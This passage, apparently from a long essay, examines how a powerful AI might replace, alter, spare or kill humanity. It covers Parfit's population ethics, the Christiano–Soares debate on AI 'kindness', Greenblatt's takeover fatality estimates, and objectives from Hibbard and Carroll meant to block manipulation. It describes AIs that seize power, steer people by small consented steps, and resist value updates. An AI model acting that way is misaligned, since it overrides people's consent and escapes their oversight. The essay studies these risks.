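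Rejecting the sum is not enough to avoid it, as Parfit shows with an argument that also describes a way for an AI to reach Z without killing anyone. Suppose ten people have lives worth 100 each. The AI adds ten more on a distant planet with lives worth 50. This harms nobody, and the newcomers are glad to be alive, so it is hard to say that the world has become worse. Then the AI shares out resources so that all twenty have lives worth 80. The original people lose 20 each, but the worse-off newcomers gain 30 each, so this looks like an improvement. The result is twice as many people, all worse off than the original ten, in a world that is apparently no worse than the first. The AI can then repeat both steps. (The figures are invented.)

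Parfit thought he might avoid the Repugnant Conclusion by appealing to what he called the *best things in life*, meaning the best kinds of creative work, experience of art and personal relationships. He first considered a choice within a single life, between a century of the highest quality and an eternity of muzak and potatoes. The eternity contains more good in total if every day adds the same small amount, but he preferred the century and thought no number of drab days could be as good for him. He suggested that a change may be for the worse if it destroys one of the best things in life, even if it brings a large net benefit to the people it affects. He called this view *perfectionism*. He also thought that Z, the vast population whose lives are barely worth living, would be less repugnant if each of its people had one of the best experiences once.

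It is hard to say where to draw the line. Mozart and muzak seem to be in different categories, but Haydn is only slightly below Mozart, other composers are only slightly below Haydn, and so on down to a bad performance of Ravel's *Boléro*. If enough of the next-best thing can always make up for losing the best, a series of small steps leads from Mozart to muzak. Parfit admitted that his view sometimes seemed crazy to him.

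Thirty years later, Parfit offered a better defence in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2016). He argued that very different goods can be compared only imprecisely. Being a fairly successful writer may be no worse than being a doctor, and being a doctor may be no worse than being a slightly more successful writer, yet being the less successful writer is clearly worse than being the more successful one. Similarly, each world in a series can be no worse than the one before it, while the last is much worse than the first. This shows that a perfectionist can consistently hold that Mozart is worth more than any number of happy lives without him, but not that this view is correct.

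The 2016 paper also changes who lives in Z, making its inhabitants more like the beings an AI might create. Parfit realised that people like us would not all lead drab lives on muzak and potatoes. Some would compose long poems in their heads and live fairly well, as some prisoners in solitary confinement have by using their inner resources. Others would find such a life unbearable. He therefore asked readers to imagine that Z's inhabitants are psychologically much simpler than we are.

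The AI's easily satisfied humans rate their lives at 0.99, so they might be happier than the people in Parfit's world Z, who have very little happiness. If that rating reflects only a small capacity for pleasure, as in Mill's contrast between contentment and happiness, their lives are like those in Z. If their pleasure is intense, a hedonist can deny that their lives are drab, and only someone who cares about the best things in life for their own sake will object. Singer describes a universe whose only inhabitants are happy sheep that graze, play and die quickly without pain. Hedonistic utilitarians would have to prefer it to a universe of people with love, knowledge and great art if the sheep had the greater surplus of pleasure over pain.

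### If the successors are not simple

The three objections are independent, and varying two details of the story separates them. The AI could kill people or wait for them to die out, and the successors could be simple or lead lives as rich and varied as the best human ones.

| Objection | Killing, simple successors | Killing, rich successors | Dying out, simple successors | Dying out, rich successors |
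|---|---|---|---|---|
| People die against their will | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Existing valuable things end | Yes | Partly, if successors keep some | Yes | Partly, if successors keep some |
| The best things in life disappear | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Humanity could die out in very different ways. In the story of the placid children, parents who wanted ordinary children would have a serious complaint, even though the AI killed nobody. If people instead freely chose to have no children, or very different ones, hardly anyone would have a complaint on their own behalf.

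The case in the last column is the hardest to call a catastrophe. Scott Alexander, in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), describes a version he could accept. AIs and cyborgs settle the galaxy while humans stay on Earth or gradually die out. The successors remember humans fondly, make art that humans would not understand, argue about politics and build monuments to great robots of the past. He contrasts this with a future in which a machine that isn't conscious turns everything into paperclips. He would judge which of the two a real future resembled by asking whether the successors were conscious, were separate individuals, and still cared about art, science and philosophy. He thinks a machine built ruthlessly for one goal might lack much of this, because music, for example, seems to be a by-product of how human brains happen to work.

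Easily satisfied humans would probably pass the first two of these tests but fail the third, because curious people want things they don't yet have.

### Utilitarians who accept replacement

Some utilitarians don't regard replacement as an objection to their theory. The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, whom Knutsson translates, thinks it is good that each of us eventually dies and makes room for people who see the world with fresh eyes. If we could create beings who were wiser, more peaceful and more inventive than we are, he asks, why shouldn't we step aside for them as well? He pictures a starry sky in which "each light that twinkles towards you is a blissful robot".

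Knutsson points out that, as far as he knows, Tännsjö has never defended killing everyone to bring this about, and may have a slow and peaceful succession in mind. The beings Tännsjö describes have "a great appetite for life", so they are not easily satisfied. The picture is attractive largely because it belongs in the last column of the table, but Tännsjö's theory doesn't limit him to that column. In *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the repugnant conclusion*, he says he believes the conclusion is true, so he must also prefer a large enough population with muzak and potatoes.

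He can add that our horror at killing is a poor guide to what is right. He holds that a doctor should kill one healthy patient to save five others with the organs, provided there are no bad side effects, and he traces our reluctance to an evolved aversion to killing by physical force. This explanation works less well for an AI that replaces humanity, because people object just as much to a painless gas or a remote-controlled weapon, and many object to the peaceful disappearance of everything they care about, even when nobody uses force.

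Other utilitarians accept the principle but deny that anyone should ever act on it. A person who planned to kill everyone would face resistance from everyone else, and would usually achieve more by compromising. The plan might also go wrong and leave a future with no happiness, or with enormous suffering. On some theories of rational choice, the person should also treat their own decision as evidence of what similar agents elsewhere in the universe will do. Choosing force would then be evidence that those agents will use force too, possibly for goals the person would hate. Utilitarians also often recommend following firm rules against killing instead of calculating case by case, because people make mistakes when they calculate.

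These are good reasons for a person to reject any such plan. They are less reassuring about an AI that nobody can overrule, which has little need to compromise and may be much better at calculating consequences. Knutsson adds that a theory that recommends following rules still counts the killing as right if it has the best results, and that such a theory might recommend calculating after all when the choice is about the whole future. Parfit replies more generally that if a theory implies that a terrible outcome would be best, its defenders can't excuse it by saying that nobody can bring the outcome about, because they would still have to regret that nobody can.

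### Is it only bias towards humans?

Another reply is that people who object to replacement are simply favouring their own kind. At Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015, according to a report that Alexander quotes, the Google co-founder Larry Page called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital forms of life.

Alexander answers with a story in which scientists detect a huge alien fleet heading for Earth and learn from intercepted messages that the aliens intend to kill everyone and take the planet's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are and are presumably conscious individuals with hopes of their own. Humans might defeat them with a trick, such as a microbe or a computer virus. Alexander bets that even Page would want to use it. He also asks whether Native Americans would have been racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out.

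The story makes a convincing case for self-defence, but it does little to show whether humans deserve special preference. Humans may resist the fleet because it is coming to kill them, and the aliens would have the same justification if a human fleet attacked their planet. Alexander accepts this reading. He bases his answer on rights to life, liberty and property, and says he would be most willing to accept replacement by an AI that didn't want to replace us by force. His case therefore supports the first row of the table and doesn't affect the other two.

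*It's OK to be biased towards humans*, an essay from an online forum, defends preferring humans to their successors. The computer scientist Richard Sutton has asked why humans should not step aside when AI surpasses them, as parents make room for their children. The essay replies that if refusing is selfish, we should be selfish. It argues that people value knowledge because it improves their lives or because they enjoy it, and that a book of wonderful theorems would be worthless in an empty universe. It adds that if we let human worth depend on one ability, such as intelligence, we will have to give way to anything that has more of it.

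This is a good argument against judging humans by intelligence alone, but the essay doesn't defend the species as firmly as its title suggests. Its author would also care about peaceful, artistic aliens and already cares about some animals, because they share certain "people-y qualities" that are hard to define. The essay therefore seems to value those qualities rather than membership of the species. Several readers proposed the capacity to suffer or to feel well as a better test. Another worried that anyone able to manufacture minds could abuse such a test. That reader argued that if someone creates a trillion beings designed to suffer unless a certain policy wins, their numbers should not decide the vote. The same rule would stop an AI from outvoting humanity with beings it had designed to be satisfied.

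A bias towards humans would also do little to prevent this outcome, because the placid children are human too. To object to them, someone would have to care about the particular people alive now, or about the things that people do and love. The essay leaves future humans to decide whether to hand over the future, which would be a safeguard if they chose freely. But an AI that could first make them easier to persuade would bring about the handover while appearing to respect their decision.

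### What permanence adds

Parfit held that a nuclear war that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed 99% of people. The usual explanation, which Rendall discusses, is that survivors could rebuild and have descendants for a very long time, whereas extinction prevents all those lives. He notes that it seems to lead back to the Repugnant Conclusion, since it bases the future's value on the number of worthwhile lives in it.

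The explanation doesn't carry over to replacement, because the successors may live for just as long and in greater numbers. Permanence makes the outcome worse only if the successors' future lacks something that humanity's would have had. If simple lives are worse than human ones by some amount each century, the loss over a thousand centuries is a thousand times the loss over one, and if they are better, the gain grows in the same way. A convinced hedonist will therefore see permanence as another point in favour of replacement.

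When nobody is sure who is right, the case for waiting is stronger if the change is permanent, though it applied to the drug as well. Suppose the future will last 10,000 centuries. Replacing humanity would make each century better by 1 unit if the hedonist is right and worse by 1 unit if the critic is right, and an AI is 90% confident in the hedonist. Replacing everyone now has an expected value of 0.9 × 10,000 − 0.1 × 10,000 = 8,000. If the AI could settle the question by waiting a century, it would go ahead only if the hedonist turned out to be right, and the expected value would be 0.9 × 9,999, or about 8,999. Waiting would have a slightly higher expected value than acting now even if the chance of settling the question in that time were only 1 in 1,000 and the AI went ahead whenever it remained unsettled.

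The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that replacement will still be possible later and that nothing is lost by waiting a century except the happiness postponed. An AI that was certain of its objective would also have no reason to wait. But the calculation doesn't depend on constraints, on Cohen's bias or on the best things in life, so a utilitarian with a little doubt has reason to accept it.

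Smart noticed that a similar consideration does not apply to his world-exploder. We normally oppose even a kindly tyrant because tyranny leads to misery in the long run, but if everyone is dead there is no long run. After a replacement, the successors would still have a future. Rich and curious successors, unlike placid ones, might decide that the AI had been wrong and bring back some of what it had ended, though not the people it had killed.

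## Would an AI that cares a little about humans keep them as they are?

The AI in the story cares about human satisfaction more than anything else. Writers who worry about an AI takeover mostly imagine an AI whose main goals have nothing to do with people, but which may have picked up a slight concern for them in training. In 2023 Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training language models on people's ratings and now heads the Alignment Research Center, argued online with MIRI's Nate Soares about what such an AI would do with humanity.

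### How little concern might be enough

An AI with no concern for people would probably kill them for the resources they depend on. Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, adds that the AI would be safer with nobody left to build a rival superintelligence. Christiano replied in the comments that the size of the AI's gain also matters, and guessed that killing everyone would increase its resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion. The main drawback of sparing people is delay, because very fast industrial growth would wreck the climate. Keeping the Earth livable might slow the AI by closer to a month than a year.

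Sparing humans would take so small a share of an AI's resources that even a tiny preference for or against human survival could decide whether it does so. Christiano calculates that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. He thinks most societies would spend far more than that on many goals, such as helping aliens or treating fictional characters well.

In a second discussion that year, he described the concern he meant as kindness. An agent is *kind*, in his sense, to the extent that it spends resources on helping whatever weaker agents exist to get what they want. He thinks humans devote well over a millionth of their resources to this, or $100 million a year on the same scale. People who care about cows care a little about what the actual cows want, and they try not to do anything that the cows would find perverse if they understood it. If they only enjoyed the look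 of cows, some highly optimised cow-shaped object might satisfy them better. An AI that was kind in this way would not want to replace people with placid children, because the children would not be the people it cared about.

Humans are the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed, and they are kind to this small degree. Christiano therefore found it strange that Soares and Yudkowsky seemed about 90% confident that an AI would be less than a millionth as kind as humans are. One objection is that he chose kindness after seeing that humans have it, and any species could pick one of its own quirks and expect to find it everywhere. Christiano agrees that this reasoning would be a mistake for a trait like the love of art. But any species that builds a powerful AI will wonder whether the AI will be kind to it, so humans aren't asking about kindness just because they happen to have it.

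Christiano took more seriously the objection that training could remove an AI's kindness. Evolution shaped human motives when our ancestors were less clever, and it might have removed our kindness if it had kept shaping us as we became cleverer. Developers keep training an AI as it becomes more capable. He thinks this would remove kindness only if kindness lowered the AI's scores in training, and today's developers often reward an AI for seeming kind.

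Nobody knows how far such training will carry over to AIs that no longer depend on human approval. In November 2026, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated the future of AI on a podcast. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, their host, Patel (2026), says an important point of disagreement is how much we can learn from the apparent niceness of current AIs.

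The comparison with humans has the same weakness as Sutskever's, since people who care about animals still farm them. Christiano answers that people kill cows because they gain something substantial, and would not kill them for an arbitrarily small benefit. His argument therefore applies only to an AI that has already won and can spare people while giving up almost nothing.

### Many ways to give people what they want

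Soares accepted part of this. He thought that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying people's preferences in exactly the right way, the people now alive would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. But he doubted that "kindness" was the right word for what a random AI might have, so he called it *pseudokindness*. He argued that most versions of it would turn out badly.

A pseudokind AI might grant everyone's wishes, in which case only the most careful people would end up alive and well. It might act on what people say they want, what their behaviour suggests they want, or what they would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, and these can differ a great deal. Soares asks whether an AI that tried to satisfy a baby's preferences would let the baby grow up.

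He also doubted that humans are pseudokind themselves, because he thought people who help weaker creatures usually also want to change them. He might spend $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish in the world, but not if the same $5 could set the fish on a path to becoming wiser creatures who understood friendship. He expected that humans who met a young alien species would teach it about friendship before granting its wishes.

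A concern just strong enough to keep people alive may be too weak to keep them unchanged. Suppose an AI gives human wishes a weight of one trillionth, and changing people would make it a tenth less successful at satisfying those wishes. It will change them if the gain to its other preferences is more than a tenth of a trillionth. The resources needed to keep people alive do not affect this choice, because the AI uses them either way. Even a slight preference of its own about what people should be like could therefore be enough for the AI to change them.

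The calculation assumes that the AI has a preference about what humans should be like. An AI without one has no reason to change them, and it might well leave them alone if it cared about them at all.

### Whether the helper asks

Christiano thought Soares had made a simple thing sound difficult. He argued that most people who try to help a creature and find that it hates their help will try something else. He granted that some utilitarians, if they didn't stop to reflect, might "help" humanity in a way that most humans would consider as bad as murder, but he regarded them as unusual. Ordinary people would ask the creatures, learn that they did not want to die, and not kill them. He imagined a weaker species that can talk, waiting for humans to arrive and wondering whether the humans will kill everyone or remake its society into something just as bad. He thought the second outcome would be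 odd, since the humans could simply ask the species what it wanted.

Soares replied that the creatures might not dislike the help. Their preferences might be inconsistent, so they could agree to every step and still end up with an outcome they would have rejected at the start.

Suppose a woman has 100 units of ambition and would refuse any treatment that took away more than a tenth of what she has. Every year the AI offers her a calmer life in return for 5% of the ambition she has left. Each offer is within her limit, so she accepts. After 45 years she has about 10 units. She would have refused that result at the beginning, but the AI only asked her about one year at a time.

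Bob came to approve of the conspiracy theories, but he objected to the first act of influence. The woman never objects, so an AI that consulted her every time would notice nothing wrong. To catch the problem, it would have to tell her where the whole series of treatments was likely to lead and care about her answer.

Christiano does not think an AI needs a full theory of what people would want under ideal conditions to avoid outcomes as bad as death. People who try to respect others' preferences usually respect their independence too. Another participant added that a helper afraid of doing damage can leave others alone, and that someone who cares about other people's preferences can also care about how those people would like their preferences to develop. Soares worried that humans given great power before they had the wisdom to use it could easily ruin themselves. He noted that some teenagers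 would permanently commit themselves to a foolish philosophy if they could.

Christiano would start from about a 50% chance that another kind of mind would care about weaker creatures in some intuitively reasonable way, since humans do. He thought arguments about the peculiarities of human evolution might lower that to 10%, but not to 0.1%. Soares could believe that a concern for granting wishes was fairly common, but he was much more sceptical about a concern for doing right by people.

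A later contributor to the debate gave a reason to side with Soares. Humans learned to help one another well partly because, over thousands of years, people complained about clumsy or domineering help and the helpers often had to listen. A medieval king with unlimited power might have made his family miserable while sincerely loving them. An AI that nobody can overrule would be under no pressure to listen, so it would have to learn to do so before it took over.

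Current language models provide a little evidence on whether an AI would insist on people's consent. In *What Futures Do AI Models Want?*, Gundlach (2026) asked models from several companies about the long-term future. They were fairly comfortable with digital minds replacing biological humans, in some cases even when the humans had not chosen it. They also tended to accept people handing their decisions over to AI if the gains in welfare were large enough, though they generally rejected bargains with rogue AIs. Gundlach describes the work, which took about two weeks, as exploratory, and he has not yet tested how robust the answers are. A model's answer to a hypothetical question is also weak evidence of what it would do with real power. Still, the answers do not suggest that these models treat consent as a strict requirement.

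### An edited humanity

Soares had expected a misaligned AI to kill existing humans, but by the end of the exchange he said the conversation was persuading him that it might keep them and warp them in a direction it preferred. Haphazard training might commonly produce preferences about existing creatures, and he put the support for this at a threshold of at least 1 in 1,000. He had not settled his view. His main guess was still that people would simply die, and he was unsure whether his confidence in that should be above 90%.

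How much the two men disagreed depends partly on what counts as dying. Under his own post, Soares wrote that he found it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about "something kinda like humans". But if the AI then built an optimised copy of humanity, he would not describe that as letting us live. He compared this with people who decide to preserve nature and then redesign it to end the suffering of wild animals.

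One commenter doubted that such a result would be so bad. They bet that even if an AI had some strange idea of what is valuable about humans and produced extremely optimised versions of them, these would still be people in the ways that matter. That depends on what the AI optimises. An AI that valued human conversation might produce talkative, curious and recognisably human beings, while one that valued human approval might produce something like the creatures in *AI 2027* that spend all day admiring an AI's work. Another writer imagines an AI copying everyone's state of mind at one moment of bliss and filling the universe with the frozen copies, which would hardly be people.

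Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the subject in the 2025 online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describing an AI whose training has left it with something like curiosity and a wish to conserve things. Observers might find these drives humane and call the AI partly aligned. Once superintelligent, it might preserve a version of humanity edited to suit its tastes. They argue that a preference for keeping humans would be mixed up with everything else the AI liked, because an AI's small preferences do not operate separately, each with its own share of resources.

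They also list ways in which an AI might care about "free people getting what they want" and still spoil the future:

- It grants every wish, and humanity ends the first time someone wishes for that.
- It governs people for ever by the values of the 2020s, however much they outgrow them.
- It lets people develop but steers the development towards its own odd preferences.
- It counts nearly all animals as people and builds a paradise for nematode worms.
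- It moves everyone into a simulated world and leaves them to it, and the first person to master the controls becomes a permanent dictator.

Yudkowsky and Soares say these are examples, not predictions. They expect that AI development will never start down this path, and that if it did, the result would be stranger than anything on their list. They suspect that adopting values from one's surroundings is a human quirk, so an AI might never pick up a preference for free people. If it did, they doubt the preference would last once the AI began to examine and modify itself.

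A list of bad outcomes doesn't show how common they are, and Christiano would say that talking with the people concerned would rule out most of these. Hardly anyone would agree to the worms' paradise or the dictator, and people who had outgrown the values of the 2020s could say so. The exception is the AI that steers people's development, which is also the outcome closest to a population of easily satisfied humans. If the AI steers them slowly, they may approve of each change, like the woman who gave up her ambition.

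### Refusing to act instead of choosing the future

Christiano and Soares both asked what an AI would do with the world once it was in charge. Joe Carlsmith, a writer on AI risk who now works at Anthropic, thinks developers should aim for an AI that refuses to take charge. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, a November 2025 essay, he accepts for the sake of argument that an AI with slightly wrong long-term goals would create a nearly worthless world if it pursued them hard enough. But he wants AIs that follow instructions and reject certain actions, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power, whatever good might come of them.

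Suppose an AI cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout its training but differs from it in some unusual cases. This AI is not necessarily dangerous. It may never meet such a case, or it may respond to one in an odd but harmless way. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that has learned a slightly wrong idea of a cat. It may do well at recognising cats in unfamiliar photographs but badly at producing the most cat-like image possible, because that task has it search for whatever best fits its idea, including the mistakes.

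The same difference applies to people. An AI that tries to create the most satisfied human possible needs an idea of satisfaction that is right even in the most extreme cases. It is much easier to give an AI an idea of consent good enough for it to refuse to alter people without their informed consent, because that idea only has to work in the situations the AI actually meets, though much depends on what counts as "informed".

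Carlsmith discusses several ways this could fail. An AI that also has a long-term goal may look for the nearest plan that its rules allow. If it is forbidden to drug people, it might instead persuade them, one acceptable step at a time, and Soares's problem returns. The AI will break a rule that is too weak when the stakes are high, but a rule that is too strong may make it too cautious to be useful. Carlsmith is most hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability that have few opportunities to take over. Carlsmith (2025) makes the same argument in *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety*, a talk he gave in a personal capacity after joining Anthropic.

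He is less sure about the question that divided Christiano and Soares. A "nice" AI, meaning one that cares how things go by other people's standards, would be an exception to the rule that slightly wrong values are disastrous. He has some sympathy with the view that niceness is also a narrow target, and that humans acquired theirs through accidents that will not happen to AIs. But he notes that the usual theoretical case for the rule also implies that small differences between two humans' values would lead to disaster if either person pursued their values hard enough. Anyone who finds that implausible needs to explain why AIs are different, since otherwise they should worry about humans as well. He still calls it extremely scary to rely on superintelligent AIs with strange motives, even if they can be made to follow instructions.

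### Left alone, altered, replaced or killed

If an AI has taken over and its main goals are about something other than people, what happens to them depends on what kind of concern, if any, it has for them. The right-hand columns show what follows from each side's assumptions, including in cases that Christiano and Soares did not discuss directly.

| Outcome | What the AI cares about | If concern usually includes asking people (Christiano) | If few kinds of concern would suit people (Soares) |
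|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | Existing people getting what they want | Quite likely once the AI is secure | Possible but rare |
| Altered | Existing people, but also what they are like | Unlikely, since people would object | Possible, especially by small steps |
| Replaced | Things that resemble people | Not a form of kindness | Possible, and counts as dying |
| Killed | Nothing about people, or too little | Roughly even odds that billions die | Much the most likely |

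An AI that left humans alone would still limit what they could do. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an online forum essay, argues that humanity would probably live very well on a tiny share of the available resources but never get more. It argues that a superintelligence would have no use for people, and so no reason to exploit them as farmers exploit hens. People would then be safe if it cared about them even slightly, as humans would probably care about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. But humanity would have lost nearly all of the roughly 4 billion galaxies within reach. Yudkowsky and Soares consider that loss a tragedy even if the people left in their "terrarium" were happy.

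A reader of the essay objected that this outcome depends on the AI valuing humans by just the right amount. If it valued them slightly less, they would die out, and if it valued them slightly more, it would share power with them. In the discussion, the essay's author also mentions a way to preserve humanity that would take fewer resources. The AI could let everyone die and later restart the species with new people, using genetic data and internet archives, with AIs playing the part of the first human society.

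In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates how likely these possibilities are if misaligned AIs have already seized effectively all power. He thinks it about 85% likely that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and about 20% likely that a small motive would not be enough, for example because rival AIs were racing one another. These estimates imply a roughly 70% chance (0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68) that a small motive exists and protects people from the AIs' industrial growth.

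He then adds the people who would die in the takeover itself and those an AI would have its own reasons to kill. Overall he expects about half of the people alive to die and puts the chance of human extinction at about 25%. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

Greenblatt counts a person as dead if an AI, without their informed consent, changes them into an extremely different person. One of his examples is an AI that rewires everyone's brain to approve of it, which he thinks unlikely. Such cases fall under his third cause of death, an AI that actively wants to kill people or do something equivalent to them. He gives that cause an 8% chance of producing many deaths. Even if all of those cases were alterations, an altered humanity would be only about a third as likely as extinction. He gives no separate figure for replacement, because he counts humanity as extinct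 if everyone now alive has died, even if the AI later creates new humans.

One of his readers ranked these outcomes differently. The reader thought there was at most a 10% to 15% chance that the AIs would have even a slight motive to keep people alive, and that most of that chance came from the hope of trading with aliens. If some goal about humans did remain after training, the reader guessed that 99% of the time (a figure the reader admits to making up) it would lead to crude simulated humans who praised the AI round the clock. On this view, a goal about humans would usually lead to replacement, but AIs would rarely have such a goal.

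These estimates don't cover an AI whose developers succeeded in giving it the goal of maximising human satisfaction. Such an AI would have a strong reason to alter or replace people, so if it took over, those outcomes would be far more likely than 8%. The estimates are low mainly because Greenblatt and others doubt that an AI that takes over would have such a goal. Greenblatt notes that AIs might develop goals about humans because humans are so prominent in their training. But he expects that, on reflection, most would settle on goals less specifically about the people now alive.

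### Christiano's warning

Christiano's argument about kindness concerns what happens after a takeover, and he has never suggested that a takeover would be acceptable. In the 2023 exchange he wrote that a takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions of people. He thought the most likely cause was a war between AIs, in which one side might gain a decisive lead by growing a few days faster at humanity's expense. Weaker AIs might also kill people to carry out threats or because they had no other way to stay safe. An AI's willingness to spend a trillionth of its resources on humans would not protect them in those circumstances.

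Christiano has since become more alarmed. In a public lecture in Toronto on 9 November 2026, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He said the odds would be something like a coin flip if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hoped for much better odds, but thought the risk would remain exceptionally high even with realistic government action.

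In September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). In mid-November he told Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026) that the risk of a takeover in the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. He stresses that all such figures are personal judgements.

Christiano also said in the lecture that an AI takeover would end human self-determination even if nobody died. Anyone who wanted to stop the AIs, including the president of the United States, would be as helpless as one person trying to stop the US military. People could then turn down a calmer temperament or more placid children only as long as the AIs let them.

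## Objectives meant to prevent it, and what they cost

An AI that nobody can overrule will leave people as they are only if its objective gives it no reason to alter or replace them. Researchers have proposed several objectives with that aim. Under most of them, some kind of change in people does not affect the AI's score, so the AI also has no reason to bring about good changes of that kind.

### Hibbard's three repairs

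Hibbard's first average asks the people in a possible future to rate that future, so an AI can gain by changing the raters. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* repairs this in three ways. People as they are now do the rating, only people alive now are on the list, and anyone who has died counts as zero. Equation 7.9 gives the rating for one person *d*:

u_d(z_x)(h_d(z′)) = Σ P(z″ | z_x) w(z″) / Σ P(z″ | z_x)

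In the earlier equation, both places on the left held z′, the possible future. Here the first holds z_x, the moment of judging. To find the rating, the AI runs two copies of its model of the world, one at the moment of judging and one in the possible future. The modelled person in the first copy briefly explores the second through pictures and sound, choosing where to look, and then rates it with a number between 0 and 1. As before, w(z″) is that number and P(z″ | z_x) is the probability of the exchange that produces it.

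Four more equations turn this rating into an objective. Equation 7.10 averages it over the states the person might be in at the moment of judging, since the AI can't be sure which state that is. Equation 7.11 averages over everyone on the list, 7.12 averages over the ways the future might turn out, and 7.13 sets the moment of judging to the present. The AI can still alter people, but their later opinions no longer affect its score.

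The earlier example had ten ordinary people who score 0.8 each and simplified people who score 1.0. Suppose also that the ten don't mind newcomers, but would rate a future in which the AI had simplified them at only 0.2, and one in which it had killed them at 0. The average scores are then:

| What the AI does | Everyone alive rates their own life | Fixed list, dead count as zero | Fixed list, present people judge |
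|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the ten alone | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Adds 990 simplified people | 0.998 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Kills the ten and creates 1,000 simplified people | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Simplifies the ten | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The fixed list and the zero for the dead remove the incentive to replace people, but they don't stop the AI from altering them, which only judging by present people prevents. In the last column, the ten people's dislike of being killed counts against replacing them. The zero does not apply there, because Hibbard's equation, read strictly, gives a zero to someone who is dead at the moment of judging, and nobody on the list is dead yet.

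These protections depend on how well people can judge a future from a brief visit. Hibbard admits that people judge a life less accurately by looking at it than by living it, but he expects them on the whole to give catastrophes low marks. That is plausible for a handful of likely futures, but an AI that searched a vast number of them for the highest mark might find one that looked wonderful only during the visit. If most of the judges were convinced hedonists, they would approve of the drug in the water even after seeing everything.

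The fixed list has its own drawback, because a child born tomorrow matters to the AI only to the extent that someone on the list cares about the child. If the dead count as zero, nothing the AI does for anyone can change its score once everyone on the list has died.

### Why Hibbard wants the values and the list updated

Hibbard wants both the values and the list of humans to be updated over time. He expects people to become richer, more intelligent and better educated, and says they would regard it as a catastrophe if AI systems still ran the world by the values people used to hold. Few people today would want to live under the prejudices of past centuries. He therefore has the AI relearn people's values periodically, perhaps at every step. He also suggests that the list's current members decide by consensus who counts as human, so that beings created in new ways can join.

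Updating the values creates a dilemma, which he describes in his chapter on AIs that evolve. If the AI learns from experience how valuable its actions are, and each year's values come from that year's people, it will learn that making people easier to please increases that value. If it instead uses the values of a single date in all its calculations, it has a reason to block the next update, because the update would direct its future actions towards different values.

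Hibbard chooses to keep updating and adds a filter. After an action, the AI compares two ratings of the same later events:

δ(n) = rating by people as they are at a later time n − rating by people as they were just before the action

A positive δ suggests that the action made the judges more generous. In the strictest of Hibbard's three versions, the AI gets no credit for an action if δ is positive at any later time. The second version uses the average of δ over all later times, and the third uses its trend. Hibbard says a designer must choose one but does not say which.

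The drug in the water fails the strict test. If people would have rated drugged life at 0.30 beforehand, and people on the drug rate it at 0.97, δ is 0.67. But suppose an AI opens schools in a region where few people can read, and people there rate a life full of books at 0.5 beforehand and 0.8 afterwards. δ is 0.3, so the schools earn no credit either. Hibbard expects an advanced AI to improve education and names education as a major driver of changes in human values, so the strict test would penalise some of the progress that was his reason for wanting updating. The looser versions allow more of this progress, but they also allow an alteration whose effect on the ratings later reverses.

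The filter also compares people before and after an action rather than with and without it. So if a new religion made everyone more grateful, whatever the AI had done just beforehand would look suspect.

Updating the list makes replacement possible again in a similar way. Parents would surely vote to count their placid children as human, so the vote offers little protection, and the filter would have to catch whatever the AI did to make the children placid. Hibbard has no proof that his AI would keep to its design as it evolved. He recommends estimating the probability that it will not, and minimizing it.

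### Holding an AI to people's first wishes

Without the updates, Hibbard's objective closely resembles what Carroll and colleagues call the *initial reward* objective. In their notation, θ₀ is the person's cognitive state at the start, and that version of the person scores every later step:

U_IR = Σ R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed over the steps t = 0, 1, …, H − 1

Developers can end up with this objective without choosing it. They often train an AI by learning a model of what people want and rewarding the AI according to that model. If the model captures one person's wishes on one day, the AI keeps serving those wishes even if they change. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot trained on his current preferences. He initially approves of some unhealthy patterns of thought, so the chatbot encourages them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

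This is *lock-in*. It looks harmless in Bob's case if the AI meets him before he believes any conspiracy theories, because natural Bob wants to see none and the AI shows him none. If he already believes them when the AI first meets him, it keeps showing him the theories. If he then happens to lose his belief, the AI will influence him back into it and ignore his objections. Retraining the AI periodically may not help, because a believer will still say he wants the theories when asked again. Similarly, an AI with this objective introduced to an already placid population would keep it placid.

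The objective can also push people away from their first wishes. An AI that maximised real-time reward would leave the would-be poet as he was, but an AI with this objective urges him to write. It then keeps him writing even though he hates the life, because it counts only his earlier self's scores.

### Eight ways to choose whose judgement counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, each with a different rule for which version of a person should judge what the AI does.

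| Notion | Who judges | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards the AI for changing people so that they give higher scores |
| Final reward | The person at the end, looking back | Gives the AI even more freedom to influence, since earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Locks in old wishes, and can lead people into lives they come to hate |
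| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the AI | Gives up on helping people to grow beyond that, and can still reward unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the AI must leave their preferences to develop as they would have without it | Often leaves the AI nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | The person now, with the AI looking one step ahead | Still rewards quick tricks such as clickbait, and makes the AI less capable |
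| Privileged reward | One version that the designers consider correct | Requires someone to decide which version is correct, and can still lead the person away from it |
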